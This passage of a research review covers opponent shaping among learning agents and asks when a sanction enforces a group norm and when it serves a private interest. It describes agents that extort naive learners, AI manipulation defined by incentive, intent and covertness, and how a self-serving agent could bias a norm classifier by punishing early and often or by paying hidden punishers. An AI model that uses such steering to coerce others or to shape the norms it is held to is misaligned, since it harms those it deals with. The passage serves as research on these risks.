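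Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, get similar behaviour from a small change to the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is the difference between the return that follows it and the return the agent expects on average from that situation. An ordinary agent makes an action more or less probable according to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

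A¹ₜ + βγ · (sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A¹ₖ over all earlier times k) · A²ₜ

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for agent 1. The final factor is positive if the present move is good for agent 2. Their product changes how likely agent 1 is to repeat the move:

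| How the game has gone for agent 1 | Move that helps agent 2 | Move that hurts agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, and a partner that always defected could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero when the two policies already form a Nash equilibrium. This protects cooperation between tit-for-tat players, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot move agents out of it.

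The method requires little enough computation to be used on language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games. Language models tend to start out cooperative, but these became greedy in every game. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with its moves renamed A and B, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read about it. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much the coins are worth to it, and each sends one message before both submit a claim. If the claims add up to more than the supply, the players get coins in proportion to what they claimed. If a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and both claim everything, the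 pair earns an average of 5.5 per coin, when it could have earned 10 by giving them all to the player who values them more.

Greedy agents trained in this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily when set to a low level of reasoning. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. Piche and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a naive learner against it. The learner failed to exploit the model, which steered it towards cooperation that benefited both. The exploitative shaper in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* had trained only against naive learners, whereas Piche and colleagues' models trained against current and earlier versions of themselves. This fits the view that agents learn fairer terms from partners that can steer them in return.

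Training requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, but running the trained model does not. Two companies with competing agents would have to share that information or estimate it during training.

### When each agent expects the other to give way

Mutual steering can also end badly. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a crash, a LOLA agent averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, which averaged −0.97. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each. The two players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the pair must have crashed about 86% of the time. Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01, and two naive learners, which do no steering, did about as well.

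Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, explain this kind of failure with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. Rider 1 pedals with force x and rider 2 with force y, and each tries to minimise a loss:

rider 1: (x + y)² − 2x
rider 2: (x + y)² − 2y

Both agents lose by pushing hard against each other, but each gains by pedalling forwards. Naive learners with small steps settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. Two LOLA agents, which try to steer each other, do worse in this game. With a step size of 0.1, they settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Each pedals harder because its update assumes the other will ease off in response, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

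Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), weakens the shaping part of the update when it pulls strongly against the direction the agent would take if it only anticipated its partner's next step. SOS also weakens it when the agents are close to a point where neither has reason to change. SOS brought the average loss in the tandem game back to zero and still mostly produced tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

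An obvious possible explanation is LOLA's false assumption that its partner is naive. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) removed this assumption by training a pair of update rules so that each correctly anticipates the other. This made learning more stable in several games. But the paper also proved that two agents can anticipate each other correctly and still move away from every stable outcome in the tandem game, so the false assumption cannot be the whole explanation. In the paper's tests of Chicken, COLA agents swerved and SOS agents crashed. LOLA agents crashed when they used the usual approximation of their objective and swerved with the exact version.

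LOLA's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on technical choices. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA agents often end up always defecting when their policies are neural networks instead of tables of five probabilities. LOLA can also update two networks differently when they behave identically, because their parameters differ. The paper's alternative, POLA, limits how much an agent's behaviour changes in each update rather than how much its parameters change, and it reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably.

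### Unequal partners and larger groups

The three-step argument is most convincing when the two agents can hurt each other equally. Willi and colleagues tested a game where they can't, a form of the ultimatum game in which the first player can split $10 only evenly or 8 to 2. When the agents assumed that their partners learned in small steps, every method ended in the uneven split. When they assumed larger steps, COLA agents consistently reached the even split, while LOLA and SOS agents did not. Mutual steering can therefore offset a stronger bargaining position, but in this game that required agents that anticipated each other correctly.

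Two agents that can both steer also may not cooperate. LOLA can steer other learners, but M-FOS, which plans over many more updates, kept LOLA's payoff below that for mutual defection.

The first step of the argument relies on unequal learning speed. The naive learners in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments updated after every batch of episodes, and the shapers only after a long series of them. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent adapted within games but never between them. In both cases, the agent that adapted only on the short timescale was extorted, and cooperation appeared when both partners also learned on the longer one. These results don't show how far apart in speed two shapers could be before one began to extort the other.

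*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tests Advantage Alignment on larger groups in a simulated economy. For 100 simulated years, five companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The original settings created hardly any conflict between private and common interests, so the researchers made spending on climate 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than ordinary reinforcement learning, and reached the same final climate risk with less spending. It kept working in groups of up to ten agents, while agents trained directly on the group's total reward did badly once there were more than four.

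This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that independent agents would steer one another into cooperating, because one set of parameters controlled all the companies, another controlled all the investors, and the training was centralised. Duque and colleagues also trace some of the cooperation to a side effect of training. An agent's estimate of its expected return lags behind its improving policy, so for a time its returns exceed the estimate. The bracketed sum in the formula then tends to be positive, and the extra term pushes the agent towards whatever benefits the other agents, even if they have done nothing to earn it. When the extra term has a certain strength, this is the same as training every agent on the total reward. The effect is close to built-in altruism early in training, and it fades as the estimates catch up.

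### A norm or a balance of power

The result could reasonably be called a norm. In the mixed groups, agents that cannot tell in advance whom they are facing come to reciprocate with one another, and they sustain this by answering defection with defection. This habit is shared by many strangers and backed by sanctions, so it meets much of Leibo and colleagues' definition.

However, how agents treat a partner depends on whether it can retaliate. The COALA-PG agents that cooperated with each other also extorted the naive learners in their training group by first teaching them to cooperate. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not resemble tit-for-tat. A norm against defection would protect a partner that cooperates unconditionally too, since it has broken no rule of cooperation, but such a partner is an ideal target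 for agents like these.

Agents in these two-player games also punish only harm done to themselves, since there is no bystander who could punish on someone else's behalf. Advantage Alignment builds this into its formula, in which whether agent 1 rewards or punishes depends on how well it has itself been doing. In the version for larger groups, an agent that has done badly is pushed towards moves that hurt the others taken together, whichever of them was responsible. An agent that has gained from a third party's loss is pushed towards generosity, even to the agent that caused the loss.

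The outcome of these experiments is therefore better described as a balance between agents that can hurt each other. This balance is still worth having, since both partners do better than under mutual defection, and in the Cleanup experiment even the exploited learners gained something. But if one partner becomes much better at steering than the other, the same self-interest that led it to cooperate gives it a reason to return to extortion.

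## What would make a sanction the group's own

Agents that cooperate only because they can hurt each other are not enforcing a group's rule, but people disagree about what would make a sanction express one. The deciding factor could be the aim of the agent that imposes it, the pattern of sanctions across the group, or the attitudes of the agents subject to it.

In the berry game, these criteria can lead to different answers. Suppose the group has settled on red, and an agent that prefers red zaps one that planted green. If aims decide whether the sanction is the group's own, the zap is a private act, because this agent would have fired whatever the others were doing. If the pattern decides, the zap enforces a norm, because other members would have fired too. If attitudes decide, the answer depends on whether the agents expect one another to plant red, or have the neural-network equivalent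 of that expectation.

### Pattern and attitude

Leibo and colleagues define a norm by its pattern of sanctions, which suits learning agents because researchers can read the pattern from a record. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, argues that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a norm. People brush their teeth every morning and would continue if everyone else stopped, so the habit is not a norm. An observer who never sees a certain act also cannot tell whether a rule forbids it or nobody wants to do it.

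Bicchieri sets four conditions for a social norm. Enough people must know that the rule exists and applies to the situation (contingency), and they must prefer to follow it if they have two expectations (conditional preference). These are that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (normative expectations). For example, a worker who would prefer pay based on education won't ask for it if all her colleagues go by seniority. Sanctions may support the normative expectations, but Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces.

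In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms by attitudes, not behaviour. A principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that match it, and a significant proportion know that these attitudes are held that widely. Such attitudes include judging that one ought to comply and being disposed to blame those who don't. The book's imaginary "Moldovans" all disapprove of urinating in public pools and know that the others disapprove, so they have a norm against it, even though they all do it and feel guilty. Henderson (2014), in a review of the book, also describes a group with a convention but no norm. Its members are friends who lunch at the same inn every day but hate rules and would never blame anyone for staying away.

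Gaus (2014), in another review, doubts that such cases prove much. A model of norms can fail to account for the Moldovans and still predict very well what most people do, and Gaus thinks Bicchieri's model does so.

Both accounts concern people, but Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that become visible when circumstances change. Someone who habitually tells the truth may find, among liars, that the habit depended on other people's honesty. Researchers can test a learning agent similarly by changing what the other agents do. A CNM agent, the norm learner that Vinitsky and colleagues designed, should pass this test at first, because it punishes what it predicts the group would punish. Once its classifier stops learning, though, the agent would keep punishing by the old standard even if everyone else had dropped it. That standard would be closer to what Gaus calls a personal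 norm, a commitment someone keeps whatever others expect.

### When steering counts as manipulation

The sanctioner's aim matters more when the question is whether it is manipulating someone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper focuses on manipulation of people, but much of its analysis also fits agents that steer each other.

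A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. LOLA's extra term makes this incentive explicit by measuring what the agent gains from changing its partner's policy. One remedy that Carroll and colleagues discuss is to train a system as though its outputs had no effect on the person, which is how a naive learner already works.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective. This separates systematic influence from accidents. One can look for intent by changing what the influence can achieve and seeing whether the system adapts. Khan and colleagues did something close to this when they froze a learner's policy, and their shaper stopped teaching.

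Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes this the core of its definition, in which an AI system covertly steers a user towards an objective hidden from them. But an extortioner's threats also work in the open, so a definition that requires secrecy leaves out much self-serving pressure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

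Whether a partner was harmed depends on what its outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues consider one definition in which an action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's naive partner did better than it would have with another naive learner, but worse than under mutual cooperation. M-FOS's partner did worse by both comparisons.

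Even a clear case of manipulation can involve a real norm. Bicchieri points out that anyone who knows which cues bring a norm to mind can use them to change behaviour, for good or ill. An agent's private aim therefore doesn't show that the rule it enforced was private.

Five tests can help tell whether a sanction enforces a group norm or serves a private interest. Each changes something about the sanctioner, the target or what they know, in a real or thought experiment, and checks whether the sanction or the compliance continues.

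### Does the sanction follow the act, whoever does it?

A norm is a general principle, so the same conduct should get much the same response whoever the target is. M-FOS fails this test because it responded differently to the same cooperation at different times. Researchers can run the test by swapping the target, as Yang and colleagues did with their scripted cleaners.

But many norms treat people differently on purpose. Sunstein (2016), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, mentions the deference that people are supposed to show to a boss, a teacher or a senator. These roles could be written into the rule, but then any favouritism could be defended in the same way. A self-interested agent can also be impartial. A harvester gains from a clean river whoever cleans it, so it has reason to reward any cleaner. Failing this test is therefore stronger evidence of private interest than passing it is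 of a group norm, provided that no recognised role explains the difference in treatment.

### Do uninvolved agents apply it too?

A victim who punishes may want revenge or may want to stop the offender from doing it again. A bystander who has lost nothing has less reason to punish unless the act breaks a rule. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) tested whether observers see punishment this way in *The source of punishment matters*. They told 122 students about a player who had kept 80 of 100 points and given 20 to someone else. Half the students learned that the recipient had called this player selfish, and the other half learned that an uninvolved third player had. The students then divided 100 points themselves, with no risk of punishment.

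| Average points | After blame from the victim | After blame from a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Students expected others to give | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Students thought others would approve of giving | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| Students gave | 31.5 | 37.1 |

A second experiment, with 120 students and monetary penalties, found the same pattern. In both experiments, the students' generosity was related to what they expected others to do, not to what they thought others would approve of. Bystander punishment seems to have worked mainly through what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations.

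The extra person in third-party punishment may account for part of the effect. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* notes that studies of punishment by victims usually involve two players, while studies of punishment by third parties usually involve three, and that people punish differently in front of an audience. The stories that Chen and colleagues told their students also differed in the number of people.

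Among learning agents, bystanders can punish less accurately than victims. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, had groups of five agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes, with 20 runs of each version. After every round, either the players could punish each other or randomly chosen outsiders could punish them. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3, but an agent that punished a defector got 12 back, a net gain of 2.

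At first, victims often punished partners that had cooperated. From about episode 140 they learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose quickly at around episode 350. Outsiders produced more cooperation, and produced it sooner, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that the outsiders met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. The misdirected punishment reduced rewards, and groups that relied on victims ended up with more total reward than groups that relied on outsiders. Groups that allowed both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but had the lowest total reward.

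Dasgupta and Musolesi's outsiders had no stake in the game they judged, but they gained from punishing. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which third-party punishment stopped signalling a norm once the third party gained from it. So a test for uninvolved enforcers has to cover their rewards as well as their role in the game.

The test can also miss a group norm, because some norms leave punishment to the victim and a two-player game has no bystanders. When bystanders do punish, they may be norm learners that picked up the habit from a few self-interested agents.

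### Does it continue when it no longer pays the sanctioner?

LIO agents fail this test, since they dropped payments that brought them no benefit. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents behaved similarly. In a version where punishing a defector returned 7 points instead of 12, for a net loss of 3, no group learned to punish or to cooperate. This was true even in groups where agents chose partners by reputation and improved their own by punishing defectors.

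On the other hand, groups often reward enforcement, and with good reason. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors provides a public good, which others can enjoy without punishing anyone. A police officer who would quit without a salary still enforces the law, and the agents that Köster and colleagues rewarded for punishing still enforced the taboos.

Punishing at a loss doesn't show that the punisher is upholding a shared standard either, because people also pay to punish those who behaved better than they did. In the experiments in *The cost of noise*, average spending on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher rose from 0.42 to 0.93 monetary units when conditions were very noisy.

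### Does the sanctioner accept it when it is the one at fault?

Brennan and colleagues think that norms exist mainly to make people accountable to one another, by giving others a recognised right to determine how they behave. An agent that imposes a rule on others but doesn't follow it itself is hardly accountable in this sense. Punishment by a victim is weak evidence that the punisher follows the rule. According to research that Chen and colleagues review, people who have themselves defected punish a defector who harms them just as other victims do. People who punish as third parties, by contrast, behave more cooperatively than those who don't punish.

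For a learning agent, acceptance has to be defined by something a researcher can observe, such as the agent not retaliating against its punisher, or predicting that others would punish its own conduct. A CNM agent's classifier also learns from the zaps that hit the agent itself, so it should label a colour as punishable as readily on that agent as on any other.

Accepting a rule is different from obeying it, as the guilty Moldovans show. An agent may also take its penalties without complaint because it thinks breaking the rule is worth them, like a rich driver who parks wherever he likes and pays the fines. And some norms openly exempt the enforcer, such as the one that lets a teacher send a pupil out of the room but not the other way around.

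### Would recipients still comply if they knew how it was chosen?

If compliance depends on the recipient's ignorance, the sanctioner is probably exploiting that ignorance. Lu and colleagues nearly tested this directly when they let the learner adapt to M-FOS's next policy in advance, which stopped M-FOS from exploiting the learner's slowness.

The same experiment also shows a weakness in the test. The learner then gave in to steady extortion, so a credible threat can still work when it is fully disclosed.

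Real norms may also fail the test, since people might drop a custom if they discovered that it began as an accident or a joke. On Bicchieri's account, they would often keep it, because they comply based on what they expect of one another now, and the discovery need not change those expectations. A stricter test could also remove the threat and ask whether recipients would still comply, but this would rule out many norms that people follow partly because they fear disapproval.

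### Four cases

The table below applies the tests to the harvester that pays a cleaner, an extortioner with a fixed strategy, a group of CNM agents, and an agent that files false reports to get its rivals removed. The verdicts are judgements based on how these agents work and, where possible, how they behaved. The researchers who built the agents did not make these judgements.

| Test | Harvester | Extortioner | CNM group | False reporter |
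|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the act, whoever does it? | Mostly, though it later paid for misses too | Partly: its terms are constant, but it sometimes defects after mutual cooperation | Mostly, though agents also zap rivals over food | No: it reports rivals whatever they did |
| Uninvolved agents apply it? | Unknown: there are only two agents | Unknown: there are only two players | Yes | No, though an authority carries out the penalty |
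| Continues when it no longer pays? | No | Yes, but only because its strategy can't change | Yes, as long as the built-in bonus lasts | Probably not |
| Sanctioner accepts it when at fault? | No sign of it | No: its terms allow it to defect more | Probably | No |
| Recipients comply if they know? | Yes, if the pay covers the work | Yes: cooperating is still the best reply | Probably, while others keep enforcing | No: complying doesn't protect them |

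The number of tests a sanction passes is a poor measure of whether it belongs to the group. The extortioner passes two, one because it can't learn and the other because its threat is effective, and neither reason involves a shared standard. The harvester's arrangement may be both private and fair. The two tests that best separate the extortioner from the CNM group are whether uninvolved agents apply the sanction and whether the sanctioner accepts it in return. Both are hard to run in the two-player games where researchers have mostly studied shaping.

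### Norms that favour one side

A rule can pass all five tests and still serve some members at the expense of others. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit called such rules norms of partiality. As Sunstein explains, she started from an unequal arrangement in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The worse-off side can still narrow the gap by a move that hurts both, such as a strike. The better-off side may respond with force, make concessions, or try to hide its advantage. A norm can work better than any of these because it makes rebellion seem wrong as well as harmful to those who rebel. Ullmann-Margalit's main examples were rules about property and inheritance.

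A field of red berries has this structure, since agents that prefer red get twice as much from it as agents that prefer green. The green-lovers gain nothing by planting a few green berries. If they planted enough other colours to produce an even mix, everyone would get less, but all would get the same amount. A norm of zapping anyone who doesn't plant red makes them lose more by doing this. It may still be the group's norm in every respect, since green-lovers enforce it too and red-lovers that plant blue also get zapped.

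Some critics doubt that norms of partiality are a separate kind of norm. Sunstein notes that Ullmann-Margalit had trouble finding clear examples, and that private property can also solve a prisoner's dilemma that would otherwise hurt everyone. The red field likewise leaves green-lovers better off than an even mix would, but a norm can benefit everyone and still give one side most of the gain.

Scholars also disagree about whether the favoured side consciously plans these norms. Piper (1988), in a review of the book, quotes Ullmann-Margalit's description of them as "a sophisticated tool of coercion" but complains that she denies any conscious plan without offering another explanation of how they arise. If the favoured side often has no plan, a test that looks for a self-serving aim will miss many of these norms.

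The attitudes of the people such norms disadvantage may not expose them either. Sunstein says people may put up with these norms because they have come to prefer their lot, as ordinary colonial Americans seem to have done when they walked while gentlefolk rode. Or they may resent it and keep quiet for fear of the consequences. The two groups would look alike in a record of sanctions, though only the resentful are likely to rebel once they learn that many others feel the same.

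*Inequality and Indignation* (Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein, 2002) adds that moral indignation can lead disadvantaged people to resist even when they expect to lose by resisting. Naive learners have nothing like indignation, so partial norms may be more durable among them than among people.

### What punishment can keep in place

A stable pattern of punishment is also very weak evidence that the rule is worth having. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In a simple version of the reasoning, complying reduces an agent's reward by c and being punished for breaking the rule reduces it by p, so the agent does better by complying whenever p is greater than c. If the group also punishes members who fail to punish, the same reasoning applies to enforcing the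 rule, and neither case depends on what the rule achieves.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested this with people in groups of four. Each unit a player contributed to a common fund returned 0.2 to every member, so the group lost a fifth of whatever its members gave. Contributions averaged 0.7 units a round when players couldn't punish and 3.4 when they could. In a version where the group broke even, they averaged 1.6 without punishment and 5.6 with it. Most punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones.

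Abbink and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. The players might have been enforcing a norm of contributing, or some might have been using fines to extort money from the rest. The record of who punished whom fits both. The researchers then showed the rules of the losing game to new participants and paid them for guessing how most others would rate each level of contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Some participants also saw the record of an earlier group that had played with punishment. The more that group had punished, the more strongly they tended to condemn giving nothing.

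The attitudes people reported are good evidence that a harmful norm existed, but they are not conclusive, because Abbink and colleagues could not rule out that people thought contributing was right whatever others believed. The results also suggest that punishment can strengthen a bad norm in the eyes of onlookers, which is a risk for any agent that learns norms from sanctions.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), found people punishing high contributors in public-goods games. This is sometimes self-serving. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention that agents competing for partners may punish a cooperator to lower its standing. But if a group had a norm against outdoing everyone else, punishing a high contributor would enforce it. The target can't tell from the penalty alone whether it enforces a norm or serves the punisher. As *Antisocial punishment in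 two social dilemmas* points out, a player who doesn't know who imposed a penalty faces the same incentives whether it came from a free rider or a full cooperator.

Dasgupta and Musolesi avoid the problem by deciding in advance that punishing defectors is just and punishing cooperators is unjust. This is reasonable in a simulation, but it means the designers, not the agents, chose the norm.

### Private beginnings

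Private aims can also produce rules that serve everyone. An agent that zaps green planters only because it likes red may start a custom that fills the field with one colour, which benefits everyone. The norms in Vinitsky and colleagues' groups may have begun in a similar way, with zaps over food. Henderson lists similar routes among people. A powerful class may settle on a norm that the rest then adopt, or a convenient habit may gradually become something people hold each other to.

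The origin of a sanction is therefore a poor guide to whether it now belongs to the group. The pattern of sanctioning across the group is better evidence, especially if uninvolved agents apply the sanction and the sanctioner submits to it as well. Where the pattern fits both a norm and extortion, as in Abbink and colleagues' experiment, only evidence about what the members expect of one another can show which it is. The sanctioner's aim still helps predict what it will do next. If a red-lover came to prefer green, it would have less reason to zap green planters, but in a group that has made the rule its own, the others would keep zapping them.

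## What a norm learner can tell from the record of sanctions

A norm learner usually has only the record of who punished whom and what the punisher saw at the time. From that record, it has to work out whether the other agents share a rule or one of them is protecting its own interest. A researcher, by contrast, can change the payoffs, swap the target or look up what the sanctioner earned to find out whose interest a sanction serves.

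### Counting sanctions and counting objectors

The norm classifier in Vinitsky and colleagues' CNM agents counts every zap equally, whoever fired it, so it estimates how often agents punish an act, not how many agents object to it. If one agent zaps often enough, the estimate can be high even when few agents object.

In a hypothetical example, sixteen agents share a field. Fifteen of them have 10 opportunities each to punish a certain act, and they punish it 5% of the time. The sixteenth punishes it at every opportunity because the act reduces its own harvest.

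| Sixteenth agent's opportunities | All opportunities | Expected punishments | Punished share of all opportunities | Average of the sixteen agents' own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 17.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 225 | 375 | 232.5 | 62% | 11% |

Each agent punishes the act at the same rate in the second row as in the first, but the sixteenth has had more chances to punish it, which it can arrange by staying close to its targets. A classifier trained on the pooled events therefore predicts punishment with a probability of 62%. This is above the 50% threshold, so every learner earns a bonus for punishing the act too. Averaging the sixteen agents' individual rates instead keeps the figure at 11%. This would need no extra information, because the public record already identifies the punisher in each event.

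The example uses the simplest version of the training method, in which every event has equal weight. In practice, zaps and restraint have equal total weight, so an act passes the 50% threshold if agents punish it more often than average. This makes the sixteenth agent's task much easier. If agents zap in about 5% of all situations, the classifier's output for an act that they punish 11% of the time would be about 70%. Ten opportunities would be enough, and averaging by agent would no longer help.

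Using the median agent's rate would help, since about half the group would have to punish the act unusually often before the median moved. But a learner using the median would miss any rule that a group leaves to a few enforcers.

### The weight of early sanctions

CNM's classifiers stop learning partway through training. To choose the stopping point, Vinitsky and colleagues ran the game without freezing the classifier and noted when its accuracy passed 90%. In the berry game, they froze it after 100 million steps at the latest and followed the agents' planting for up to 500 million. Over 500 million steps, the agents therefore spent at least four-fifths of the time enforcing a classification they could no longer update.

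Early sanctions would then have lasting weight, including any that agents imposed for private reasons. This is an inference from the design, and Vinitsky and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. Their accuracy criterion would offer little protection against private sanctions, because an agent that always punishes the same act is easier to predict than a group that punishes it occasionally. An agent trying to establish a private rule would do best to start early, while the record is short and the others are still acting almost at random.

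Freezing also protects against a self-serving agent that arrives later. That agent can still penalize its victims for an act, but it can't change what the other agents classify as punishable.

### Conduct that self-interest does not explain

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead have the learner compare what agents do with what they would do if they cared only about their own rewards. When an agent passes up something it wants, it may be following a rule.

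They add a set of possible rules to the ordinary Markov game. Each rule labels an agent's history of behaviour as compliant or not. The learner gives every rule a probability, and assumes that if a rule exists, the other agents all know it and nearly always follow it. After watching them act, it updates each rule separately:

new probability of the rule ∝ probability of the observed actions if the rule holds × old probability of the rule

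The learner finds the middle term by planning from the other agent's point of view. It works out how good each action would be for an agent that wants apples but also wants to keep the rule, and assumes the agent is more likely to take the better actions.

Suppose an agent would take an apple from a neighbour's land 90% of the time if no rule forbade it, and 10% of the time if one did. Each time the learner sees an agent leave such an apple alone, the odds that the rule exists rise ninefold. A learner that initially gave the rule a 5% chance of existing would be about 97% sure of it after three such observations.

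The test environment combined an apple orchard, a river that needs cleaning, and plots of land owned by particular agents. Three experienced agents followed five rules. One forbade taking apples from another agent's land, another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and a third required farmers to pay cleaners. A newcomer watched for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate rules. Each rule started at a probability of 5% and counted as learned once it reached 95%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each version 13 times.

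On average, the newcomer found 83% of the five rules, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were real. That share fell to 6% when the experienced agents followed just one rule. Some false rules overlapped with true ones. Others came from coincidence. For example, the newcomer inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the group avoided that state anyway because it kept cleaning. The newcomer also doubted the farmers' duty to pay, giving it an average probability of 0.4, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

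Sanctions can help a learner avoid mistaking a habit for a rule. Li and colleagues took eight NormGym rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and under six of the eight rules it still completed every task without a violation.

The method also depends on knowing what the other agents want. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, all the agents valued apples equally. If one agent had an unusual taste that the learner didn't know about, its behaviour would look like obedience to a rule. For example, an agent that leaves green berries alone because it dislikes them is hard to distinguish from one that believes it mustn't eat them.

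Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions to their experiments, because a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to comply. They also note that agents might punish strategically, to influence what others believe the norms are.

One of the two researchers had already studied enforcement as evidence of norms, in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019). Tan and Ong asked 200 people about two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker may ask for it to be returned. An onlooker who asks might be enforcing a rule or just want the tray returned, and Tan and Ong's models include both causes.

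People's belief in a rule fell when the diner left the tray and rose again when the onlooker objected. The objection also made them think that the onlooker personally wanted the tray returned. Across the two stories, models that included both norms and desires matched people's answers closely, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.98. The correlations for a model with norms but no desires were only 0.38 and 0.46, although such a model was certain to do badly on questions about desires. CNM's classifier resembles the norms-only model because it cannot attribute a zap to what the punisher wants.

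### Who punished, and what they had to gain

A norm learner could allow for the punisher's interest by comparing how likely each sanction would be with and without a norm. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, shows how far the sanction should shift the odds that a norm exists. The rates in this table are again illustrative.

| Punisher | Punishes if there is a norm | Punishes from self-interest alone | Effect of one sanction on the odds of a norm | Effect of one case of restraint |
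|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor of the target | 60% | 60% | × 1 | × 1 |
| Bystander with nothing to gain | 60% | 5% | × 12 | × 0.42 |

A competitor's sanctions, however many there are, are not evidence for or against a norm, because the competitor would have punished just as often without one. A sanction from a bystander is 12 times as likely if there is a norm as if there isn't. A learner that initially gave the norm a 5% probability would raise it to 39% after one such sanction and to 88% after a second from a different bystander.

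This learner also takes restraint into account. In the sixteen-agent example, the fifteen agents with no stake let the act pass about 142 times and punished it 7 or 8 times. Their restraint far outweighs their few sanctions, so the learner would reject the norm even with 225 punishments from the sixteenth agent. Given the same events, the classifier would recommend joining in the punishment.

Current language models seem to learn too little from acts that go unpunished. In one NormGym episode that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalized itself. A learner that overlooks unpunished acts is especially easy for a frequent punisher to mislead.

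People take a punisher's interests into account. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) described imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and may punish it. Their model assumes that observers think the authority weighs its own gain, the harm to the target and whether the punishment fits the act. In the model, observers use the authority's choice to infer what both the act and the authority are like.

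In a study of 535 people, punishment did more to convince observers that an act was wrong when the authority was the target's ally rather than a competitor. A competitor's decision not to punish was more informative than an ally's. The difference was clear when people knew nothing else about the authority, but only marginal when they had heard that it cared about justice.

Money has a similar effect. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when people know an enforcer can profit from punishing, they stop taking punishment as a sign that someone has broken a norm, and it influences their behavior much less. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2024), in *The motive matters*, kept the outcomes for the person facing punishment identical, varied only whether the scheme could benefit the punisher or a third party, and found that the self-serving version was more likely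 to backfire.

### How a sanctioner can defeat the comparison

The comparison works only if the learner knows who has something to gain, and a self-serving agent may hide this by paying others to punish. Xiao and Tan (2014), in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, studied a game in which a third party sees whether a sender has lied and can then punish the sender. When third parties could profit from punishing, most punished whether or not the sender had lied. A punisher with this incentive belongs in the competitor's row of the table, but a learner that didn't know about the payment would put it in the bystander's row.

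Even a suspicion of hidden payments weakens the evidence. If one apparent bystander in ten is secretly paid and would punish 60% of the time whether or not a norm exists, the chance of a sanction without a norm rises from 5% to 10.5%. Each sanction is then less than six times as likely with a norm as without one.

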